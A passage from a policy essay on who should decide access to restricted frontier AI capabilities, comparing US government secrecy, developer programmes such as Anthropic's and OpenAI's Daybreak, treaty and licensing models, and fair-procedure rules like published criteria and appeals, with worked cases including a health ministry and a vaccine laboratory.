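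The government has a reasonable case for some secrecy. If it published its test of cyber skills, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn what American testers look for. A list of trusted partners would show attackers which organisations have a powerful model and are worth breaking into. It would also reveal each developer's customers to its competitors. In the lawsuit, the government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

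These reasons justify keeping the test and the names secret, but they are much weaker for the framework's general rules, such as what makes an organisation eligible or which office decides. As RUSI notes, the EU's AI Act states publicly when the EU's AI Office may demand information or evaluate a general-purpose model. The comparison is imperfect because the EU regulates developers and doesn't choose their customers, but it suggests that the existence and limits of such a power don't need to be secret.

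The secrecy is also selective, because large developers know the rules while their smaller rivals have to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Open models are exempt from review, but Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Companies that want to become partners also have to guess. The law firm A&O Shearman advised them to approach the relevant agencies early, which favours companies that can afford lobbyists.

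The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to AI models before an election and denies it to the other. There's no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders can't currently rule it out, which is a serious failure of accountability.

By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the withheld records. The administration has meanwhile concentrated on safety controls inside the companies. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The announced milestones cover how companies control their models but not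 the choice of partners.

Congress could still settle who has authority. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act would give oversight to civilian officials, wants this to happen "where it can be seen and questioned". The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a statute would greatly strengthen the American government's claim to decide for Americans.

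### A government that outsiders can't vote out

Even under a perfect statute, officials would face less political pressure to correct mistakes that affect people abroad. An official in Washington who wrongly refuses an American hospital access may have to explain the decision to a member of Congress, but if the hospital is in Ghana, no American voter is likely to complain.

It is unclear whether foreign governments can become trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* raised the question in August, and in October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The White House's request that companies withhold new models from Britain's testers suggests that even close allies can't assume they will qualify.

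Foreigners sometimes have an advocate inside the country that decides their access. Trahan says that the United States relies on its Five Eyes relationships and should not have kept Mythos from those partners, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. This argument works for Australia because Australia has something to offer. A country with no bases, minerals or intelligence to share would have to depend on an American politician's sense of fairness.

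A defender of national control can answer that governments exist to protect their own citizens, and that every country's export rules affect foreigners who had no part in making them. This justifies giving priority to Americans' safety, but not ignoring the safety of foreigners. A gatekeeper that nobody abroad can question will tend to ignore it unintentionally.

### Should everyone affected have a say?

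The principle behind this complaint is what philosophers call the *all-affected principle*. The political scientist Robert Dahl's simple version, in *After the Revolution?* (1970), is that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. This would give the Ghanaian hospital a say over American access rules.

The all-affected principle would also give many other people a say. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that, taken literally, the principle gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything, because it is hard to know in advance whom a decision will affect. The people affected by access to Mythos include the patients of any hospital that a criminal might use it to attack, and some of them would vote for tighter restrictions. The principle is therefore about who should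 take part in the decision, and doesn't in itself favour broad access.

A narrower principle gives a say only to people whom a decision coerces. Arash Abizadeh used it in 2008 to argue that a country owes foreigners a justification for its border controls, because it enforces those controls against them. David Miller replied that closing one option to people isn't coercion if they keep a decent range of others. On Miller's view, being refused Mythos doesn't give a hospital a claim to take part in the decision if it can use several good alternatives. His reply is much weaker if the refusal leaves the hospital with no adequate way to defend itself.

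The most serious practical objection to giving affected countries a say is that adversaries are affected too. Russian and North Korean hospitals would benefit from a model that finds software flaws, but their governments might then be able to block restrictions aimed at their own hackers.

The objection rules out requiring unanimity, but not every way of giving others a say. Suppose a council of 20 countries needs 14 votes to approve a restriction. Blocking it would take seven members, so one hostile member couldn't do it alone. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. This would give the Ghanaian hospital a stronger voice than a distant country that only wants to antagonize Washington, but countries would keep arguing about whose stake is larger.

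The default while members disagree also matters. An adversary that blocks agreement keeps a capability from everyone if the default is restriction, or keeps it available to its own hackers if the default is access. A body dealing with dangerous capabilities would need to allow quick temporary restrictions that lapse unless a majority renews them.

The objection does not rule out a right to help shape the general criteria and to be told why a request failed. Such a right does not require showing an adversary the classified tests or letting it vote on individual applications. Some risk remains, because a hostile government can learn what to disguise even from a general rule.

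### The nuclear bargain

International bodies could give outsiders a formal role. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to share it and to negotiate disarmament. If a country breaks its inspection agreement, the agency's 35-member board can report it to the UN Security Council.

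An AI agency built this way would give countries access to restricted models in return for restraint. A country might promise not to use a model for attacks and let inspectors examine its usage records. The agency would then guarantee accounts for that country's hospitals and banks. To do this, it would need the power to test models, inspect users and make developers serve an approved country even if their own government objected. The United States would have to grant most of that power, since most of the restricted models are American.

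The United States seems to have little reason to agree to this bargain. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, so a promise of restraint from many countries was worth concessions. Few countries could train a frontier model now, and a promise not to do something a country can't afford is worth very little. Other countries could offer to prosecute hackers on their territory or control the resale of chips, which has some value. The bargain would become more attractive if cheap open models put dangerous skills within many countries' reach, though by then there would also be less to withhold.

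Inspection would also be harder for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA can measure uranium, but an inspector who reads a log of prompts may not be able to tell a defensive test from preparation for an attack. Some members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have also been disappointed with its bargain. Five countries kept their recognised status as nuclear powers, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

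A smaller part of the nuclear system may be easier to copy. Since 2019 the IAEA has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to load one large power reactor. A country in good standing with the inspectors can buy from it if its normal supply fails for reasons other than price. An AI version would run a model somewhat behind the frontier for public bodies that had lost access. It would need a developer's consent, secure computing and strong protection against theft, but it wouldn't have to decide every request for access in the world.

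### The United Nations and New Delhi

The UN's AI bodies have the broadest membership behind them but no power over access. In 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and not for their governments. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States voted against. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and its mandate excludes military uses.

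The panel can't make Anthropic hand over a model or a list of refused applicants, so it will usually know less than the developers it writes about. It would need a treaty to decide who gets access. It could help sooner by publishing evidence of which countries restrictions exclude, if developers were willing to supply the figures.

Governments came closer to promising access at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The declaration refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources. Frontier companies separately committed to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

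None of this entitles anyone to a restricted model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than seven weeks later, and no excluded country could point to a promise that the company or the United States had broken. India, which had hosted the summit, was still negotiating with Washington over access in July. The commitment on languages could help people who use unrestricted models. A useful commitment on restricted capabilities would have to name an office that accepts applications and set a deadline for answering them.

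### Licensing the person

Doctors may prescribe restricted drugs because a licensing board has checked their training and can revoke their licences. A similar board could license security professionals, and developers could then give licence-holders access to restricted AI capabilities wherever they worked. This would give lone researchers, whom company schemes struggle to vet, a way to qualify.

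Some countries already have licensing systems that could help decide who gets access to restricted AI capabilities. Singapore has licensed companies and individuals that sell penetration testing since 2022, and Ghana began licensing cybersecurity providers and accrediting professionals in 2023. These authorities can check applicants locally, which Anthropic can't easily do from San Francisco. But they don't control any AI models, so a developer would have to recognise their licences. It would do so only if it trusted each authority to resist bribes and pressure from its own country's security services. Countries would also have to share the names of people who had lost their licences, to prevent them from getting new ones elsewhere.

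Professionals know their field, but they also gain by keeping competitors out. In North Carolina, a board made up mostly of dentists told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board isn't exempt from competition law unless the state actively supervises it. A cyber board run by large security companies could exclude independent researchers in the same way, so it would need members who represent hospitals and the public.

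### A health ministry asks for access

Suppose the health ministry of a country that is neither an ally nor an enemy of the United States asks for access to a restricted cyber model. The ministry wrote the patient-records software that 300 public hospitals use, and it wants to find and fix the software's flaws. Its security team is competent, but the country's intelligence service could legally order the ministry to share the account.

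| Who decides | What it knows | Right to decide | Who could penalise a bad decision | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | The model well, the ministry poorly | Owns the model, but has no mandate from the patients | Investors and American courts, but not the ministry | A refusal or a limited account |
| The US government | The threats well, the hospitals poorly | Strong over American security, weak over foreign patients | American voters and Congress | A delay, perhaps without reasons |
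| The ministry's own government | The hospitals well, the model poorly | Strong over its own hospitals, none over possible victims abroad | Its own voters, if elections are free | Approval |
| A treaty agency | Potentially all three, with enough staff | Strong if both countries join | Member states | Approval with inspections, some years from now |
| The UN's present bodies | General evidence only | Broad membership, but no authority over access | Member states | No decision |
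| A professional board | The security team well, the intelligence service less well | Whatever the law and the developer grant it | The supervising state | Approval of named people |

The developer is likely to be too cautious because approving the ministry would bring it little revenue and some risk of scandal. The US government has the best information about the intelligence service but the least reason to care about the patients. The ministry's own government has the opposite fault. A treaty agency would probably make the best decision, but the hospitals can't wait for one to be set up.

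The three kinds of knowledge could be combined without a treaty. The developer could set the account's limits, and a licensed team from outside the ministry could run the scans and pass on only the repairs. The US government could object if it had specific evidence against the team or the ministry. This arrangement would remove most of what the intelligence service could seize, though details of unrepaired flaws would still need protection. The ministry would get less than it asked for, since its engineers couldn't question the model themselves.

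That arrangement still leaves the final decision with Americans, and the ministry could fairly object. But it would get its software repaired, which matters more to the patients in the short run than who gave approval. If the ministry instead asked for a copy of the weights to run unmonitored, the developer should refuse, and so should a treaty agency that cared about the ministry's patients as much as anyone else's.

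## What a fair access decision requires

The health ministry can't choose who decides on its application, but it can ask the decider to follow a fair procedure. *Limits to Health Care* (1997), by the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, describes one for American health insurers, private companies that decide which treatments to pay for. Patients could reasonably ask why they should accept such decisions from a company, and the ministry could ask the same about Anthropic.

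People disagree about what a limited health budget should buy, for example a last chance for a few dying patients or cheaper care for many others. Daniels and Sabin's premise, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, is that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. They called their process *accountability for reasonableness*. It has four conditions:

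- Publicity: the decider makes its decisions and its reasons public.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
- Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the decider can change it.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the decider meets the other three conditions.

Access to dangerous capabilities raises a similar problem, because some honest applicants will go without and people disagree about which ones should. But an insurer that pays for one patient's treatment has less money for the next, whereas a developer can open another account cheaply and is limited mainly by the danger each account adds. Applicants for AI access also have more reason to lie, and attackers will use the published criteria to pose as hospitals.

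Some reasons therefore have to stay secret, which conflicts with the first condition. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, puts the condition strongly: "justice cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned". Taken literally, this would make every refusal based on an intelligence report unfair. A more workable version would keep the rules public but allow some of the evidence to be secret, as long as someone independent examines it. The applicant still couldn't answer the evidence it hasn't seen.

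### Published criteria and written refusals

A gatekeeper can meet the publicity condition by publishing who is eligible, what proof it accepts and every ground on which it may refuse. This takes staff time and reduces flexibility, since an official who finds an unforeseen danger has to add it to the list before refusing anyone because of it. The strongest objection is that applicants can learn from published requirements what to forge. That risk is a good reason to prefer proof that a third party can confirm, such as an entry in a regulator's register, over documents that applicants upload themselves, but it doesn't justify secret criteria. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

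Relevance is harder to turn into a rule. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that almost any consideration has some relevance, so deciders end up with long lists and settle conflicts by intuition, which can conceal the influence of vested interests. The objection applies to AI access too. OpenAI bases approval for Daybreak, its cyber programme, on factors such as identity checks, risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Each factor is reasonable, but a large customer could gain approval on the last one because of its size, without anyone noticing. A gatekeeper can reduce this problem by naming the grounds it will never use, such as an applicant's commercial value or politics, and stating which ground decided each case.

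A written refusal should state which criterion the applicant failed, summarise the evidence and explain what would change the decision. Attackers can use these details to improve their next application. Suppose an applicant is refused because of one of eight documents and can reapply every seven days, replacing one document each time. Finding the faulty document takes four or five attempts on average, or about a month, but only one attempt if the refusal identifies it. Withholding the reason therefore delays an attacker by a few weeks, but it delays an honest hospital just as long, and honest applicants are probably far more numerous. The gatekeeper can give full reasons when a document is missing and only a general reason when it suspects fraud.

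### An appeal to someone else

The person who hears an appeal should not be the one who made the decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that the reviewer needs guaranteed access to the record, that the provider should not be able to choose which cases the reviewer hears, and that a successful appeal must lead to a visible remedy.

Appeals take little staff time if most are simple. Suppose a gatekeeper gets 10,000 applications a year and refuses 2,000, and 500 of the refused applicants appeal. At three hours each, the appeals take 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person. At thirty hours each, they would need about nine people. Delay is a larger problem for applicants than for the gatekeeper, since an appeal that takes six months is useless to a hospital under attack.

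An appeal could also reveal how the gatekeeper detects false applicants. The reviewer can prevent much of this by reading the whole file but giving the applicant only a summary. Many attackers may prefer to start again under another name rather than appeal, because an appeal leads a person to look more closely at their false identity.

The most serious objection to appeals is that they correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals. A wrongly refused hospital will complain, but nobody complains about a wrongly approved criminal until there is a victim. If the reviewer occasionally makes mistakes, a system with appeals will gradually admit more people than it should. The remedy is for the same reviewer to check a random sample of approvals and have the power to withdraw them.

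### An end date, unless fresh evidence supports renewal

Revision requires the gatekeeper to reconsider the restriction itself as well as individual refusals. For example, a restriction could lapse after six months unless the gatekeeper shows that public models still lack the capability and that the defence it is waiting for is unfinished. De Mooy proposes a similar rule for the US government's review of new models, in which the review has a maximum length and the model is released by default when that time runs out.

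Repeating the tests costs money, and officials can turn renewal into a formality. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. By law it lapses each year unless the president renews it, and every president since has done so. An end date is therefore much more useful if someone other than whoever controls access has to accept the new evidence.

The strongest objection to automatic release is that a missed deadline could release a catastrophic capability. That objection is decisive for model weights and the most dangerous biological assistance, but it is weaker for most hosted capabilities because the gatekeeper can withdraw access later. Restrictions on ordinary hosted access should therefore lapse by default, while publishing weights should always require a deliberate decision.

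### Who checks the secret evidence

Suppose American officials oppose access for the health ministry because of an intercepted message. Publishing the message could expose the source, but if nobody outside their agency reads it, the officials could cite secret evidence whenever they lacked a good reason.

British courts have dealt with this problem since 1997 by using *special advocates*, security-cleared lawyers who examine secret evidence on behalf of someone who can't see it. Once advocates have read the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held, in a case about detained terrorism suspects, that a detainee must learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. A software account matters less than a person's liberty, but the ministry could still be told that the concern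 is that its intelligence service has stolen accounts before. It could then offer a safeguard against further thefts.

The United Nations gives a reviewer more influence over its al-Qaeda sanctions list. An ombudsperson examines requests from people who want to be removed. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it or the case goes to the Security Council. This puts the burden on those who want to continue the exclusion. But the ombudsperson can't force a government to share its intelligence.

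Cleared reviewers are scarce, so this step would be slow and expensive. It should apply only when the decision depends on secret evidence. Intelligence services object that every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and that allies may share less if outsiders can see what they send. If an ally refuses to let even one cleared reviewer see its evidence, the gatekeeper should probably give that evidence little weight, except when imposing a short emergency restriction.

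### How existing programmes compare

The companies' published rules are strongest on criteria and weakest on what happens after a refusal. The table also includes the US government's arrangement for choosing early partners.

| | Anthropic's cyber programme | OpenAI's Daybreak | US framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | Detailed lists of accepted evidence | General factors, with detailed rules on account security | Secret |
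| Reply to applicants | A decision or a request for more information | No details of the checks behind a failed verification | No enforceable right to reasons |
| After a refusal | Reapply after seven days | Another attempt if the system offers one, but Support can't override the result | No enforceable right to an appeal |
| Withdrawal | At Anthropic's sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies | At OpenAI's sole discretion to protect its services or its business | Unpublished |

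If an applicant asks Anthropic for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one, it gets the lower one while the review continues, a rule other gatekeepers could copy. Anthropic's seven-day rule lets an applicant correct a mistake quickly, but reapplying doesn't guarantee that someone new will decide. Anthropic does mention appeals in its rules on identity checks, where it says staff can consult the verification records when reviewing them.

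OpenAI's terms for companies let it suspend access, without a refund, to protect "its business" as well as safety. A contract may give a gatekeeper that right, but a fair-minded hospital wouldn't accept protecting the gatekeeper's business as a safety reason.

OpenAI's handling of its own mistake shows why people need a way to appeal. OpenAI acknowledges that a technical error led it to remove some approved individuals' access. It apologised and told them to apply again, without guaranteeing that they would get their access back. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one of them says that the new application failed and that Support couldn't restore the earlier approval. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user asks OpenAI only to check whether it recorded his identity verification result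 correctly. He says Support kept replying that it doesn't allow appeals. Nobody has confirmed either report, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to refuse both users. But a reviewer could answer the second user's question in minutes without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### How vetting excludes people by accident

A gatekeeper that treats every application alike can still exclude people it meant to admit. Anthropic's identity check requires a physical government-issued photo ID and may require a live selfie taken with a phone. It doesn't accept student cards, employee badges or temporary paper documents. Each rule makes fraud harder, but a refugee with a temporary paper permit could fail the check regardless of the quality of her work.

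Affiliation requirements also exclude people. A small testing firm that applies for Anthropic's Red Team tier without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, public information about its services, and a recent client reference, test report or contract. Training for such a certificate often costs well over $1,000. Anthropic and OpenAI both require a paid plan, and OpenAI also requires individuals to own a physical security key. These costs are much harder for a volunteer in a poor country to meet than for a bank.

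Language can matter most in the legal terms. OpenAI's application form for organisations is available in Danish, but its terms are in English. They require the customer to pay for certain third-party claims if anyone uses its approved credentials in breach of the rules, and they remove the usual limit on the customer's liability. Most Danish companies can manage legal English, but a small charity elsewhere might sign without understanding the risk, or decide not to apply. Location also excludes some applicants, since OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

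A formal right to appeal does little for people who can't use it. *Challenges to fair decision-making processes in the context of health care services*, a study from Tanzania, cites a proposal by Gibson and colleagues to add "empowerment" to Daniels and Sabin's conditions, because people with little power may lack the confidence and training to take part. For AI access, empowerment would mean forms in the applicant's language, help with the paperwork and several acceptable kinds of proof. However, reviewers would have to learn how to check each additional kind of proof, and attackers would have more kinds to fake.

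Gatekeepers could find accidental exclusion by publishing approval rates for each group of applicants. American employment regulators treat it as a warning sign if one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If a developer approved 60% of applications from American non-profits and 30% of those from African ones, the African rate would be half the American one. That wouldn't prove unfairness, because the applications might differ in quality, but it would be a good reason to investigate. The developer should also count unfinished applications, because approval rates leave out people who gave up partway, such as when asked to scan a passport.

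### Nationality, or purpose, safeguards and record

A nationality rule is quick to apply and easy to check. It also looks like a reasonable precaution if some governments can force their citizens to hand over an account. The alternative is to ask what each applicant wants to do, how well it protects its access and how it has behaved.

Suppose 1,000 domestic applicants include three attackers and 1,000 foreign applicants include five. A rule that bars foreigners stops five attackers and refuses 995 honest people. If all 2,000 applicants are instead checked individually, and the check catches 80% of attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants, it does better on both counts, stopping six or seven attackers and refusing about 100 honest people. If the check catches only half of the attackers, it stops four. The nationality rule then stops one more attacker but refuses almost 900 more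 honest people. That could be justified if the extra attacker might cause a catastrophe, but for most capabilities the harm of refusing so many honest people far outweighs the benefit.

The individual check works only if applicants can't easily fake their answers, and purpose is the easiest answer to fake. In Toh and Jain's scheme for classifying AI systems, a declared purpose can move a system into a stricter tier but never into a looser one. A gatekeeper could apply the same sensible precaution to applicants, tightening its rules in response to a stated purpose but relaxing them only for safeguards and a track record that it can verify.

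An applicant's country can still be relevant as evidence about safeguards. If a law lets a government seize the applicant's account, the gatekeeper should tell the applicant and let them propose a remedy, such as having an outside team operate the model. Applicants can't fix the problem this way if a rule excludes them for their nationality alone.

### Sharing the benefit without the capability

An applicant that can't safely have the model may still be able to have much of what the model produces. These arrangements differ in what remains if the supplier withdraws:

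| Arrangement | What the institution gets | What remains after withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised use | Answers, with an expert checking each session | The answers and some skill |
| Scanning as a service | Reports and repairs | Repairs already made |
| Regional access centre | Local staff who know the users and their languages | Trained staff, and the model if the centre runs its own copy |
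| Funded place | An ordinary account without the fee | Very little |

All four leave some dependency. Funded places leave the most, because the institution depends on both the developer and whoever pays. OpenAI offers maintainers of important open-source projects a ChatGPT subscription for a limited time, at its sole discretion. Its larger subsidy, a $1 billion commitment to cyber defence, will initially favour American organisations, according to The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that the commitment also includes training and technical help. These could outlast the subsidy.

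Scanning for flaws creates less lasting dependency than it seems to, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. The outside team proposed for the health ministry could work under Anthropic's rules for managed services, which let an approved company's staff use the model on a customer's behalf if they review everything the customer receives. A regional centre substantially reduces dependency only if it runs a copy of the model. Having that copy makes the centre a target for thieves and unsuitable for hosting the most dangerous capabilities.

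### A volunteer software maintainer

Suppose a volunteer in Colombia maintains a file-compression library that thousands of products use. She gets many reports of flaws and wants a model to write exploits so she can tell which reports are real.

As an individual, she can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover developing exploits. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the tier open to individuals, is similar, though it may not be available in Colombia. Blue relaxes safeguards only on certain models, and GPT-6.2 Astra isn't one of them, so she would have to do this work with an older model.

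A fair decision would approve flaw-checking on her own library within two days and refuse general exploit development. The letter would say the gatekeeper had confirmed that she controls the project and that it is important. It would also explain that an attacker who took over one person's account could use that account against anyone, and that she could get more access if a software foundation took responsibility for the account.

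On appeal, the reviewer would ask whether it would be safe enough to approve something narrower, such as building exploits for her own library on an isolated machine. Her long record counts in her favour, but it isn't conclusive. The person who planted the XZ Utils backdoor had spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer, and exploits for that library would have been very useful to him. So the reviewer could reasonably require a second maintainer to see every result. The approval would last a year, and she could renew it by showing what she had repaired.

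### A vaccine laboratory in a low-income country

A laboratory in Sierra Leone is developing a vaccine against Lassa fever. The laboratory works only with harmless stand-in viruses, and a partner abroad does the tests that need live virus. The laboratory wants help designing the vaccine and setting up its tests. It also asks which mutations would let the virus escape the vaccine.

The gatekeeper should approve the first two requests and provide a funded place. A list of escape mutations would help someone make a virus that defeats the vaccine, so the gatekeeper should refuse the list but offer supervised use, in which an independent biologist would run the analysis and tell the laboratory which of its vaccine designs hold up best. The gatekeeper can give written reasons for these decisions without naming any mutations.

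The laboratory's appeal might argue that the ranking isn't enough, because its scientists need to know why a design fails. A reviewer with experience in vaccine research would have to decide whether it is safe to give them a partial explanation. The reviewer would also check whether the gatekeeper had marked the laboratory down for lacking an expensive security certificate when a site inspection would have provided the same evidence. At least one panel member should know the conditions in which the laboratory works. *Inequitable access to healthcare in Africa* proposes rethinking Daniels and Sabin's framework to reflect indigenous principles, and a panel from Boston and London might have too narrow an idea of what fair-minded people accept.

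Such a laboratory can already apply to OpenAI's biodefence programme. The fair procedure would mainly add a detailed explanation of a refusal and someone else to review it. It would also be more expensive, because somebody has to pay the biologist. The developer should pay at least part of this, since the restriction protects everyone.

### An election fact-checker

Nine days before a presidential election in Kenya, a three-person fact-checking group asks for a tool that detects cloned voices. It also asks for a voice-cloning model to make fake recordings of the candidates and compare them with suspicious ones.

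The gatekeeper should answer within two days. It should approve the detector, with a limit of perhaps 50 checks a day, and state how often it is wrong in Swahili and Luo, or admit that nobody has tested this. It should refuse the cloning model, and it does not need to keep its reasons secret. The group can compare suspicious recordings with genuine speeches instead, and a leaked fake of a candidate in the last week of the campaign would do the harm that the restriction is meant to prevent.

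The gatekeeper could ask a fact-checking group for published methods, disclosed funding and a record of corrections, which the International Fact-Checking Network already assesses. Membership of the network shouldn't be required, since a new local group may not have had time to join. The criteria also shouldn't depend on which politicians the group has criticised or on its legal form, which mattered under OpenAI's first rules for its image detector.

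An appeal has to end before the vote, so the reviewer would have 48 hours. She would check whether the gatekeeper had given the cloning model to any other fact-checker and whether anyone from a campaign had contacted the gatekeeper about the application. If a party objects to the approval and calls the group biased, the reviewer should hear the complaint, but the group should keep the detector in the meantime, because a ruling in its favour after the vote would not help it.
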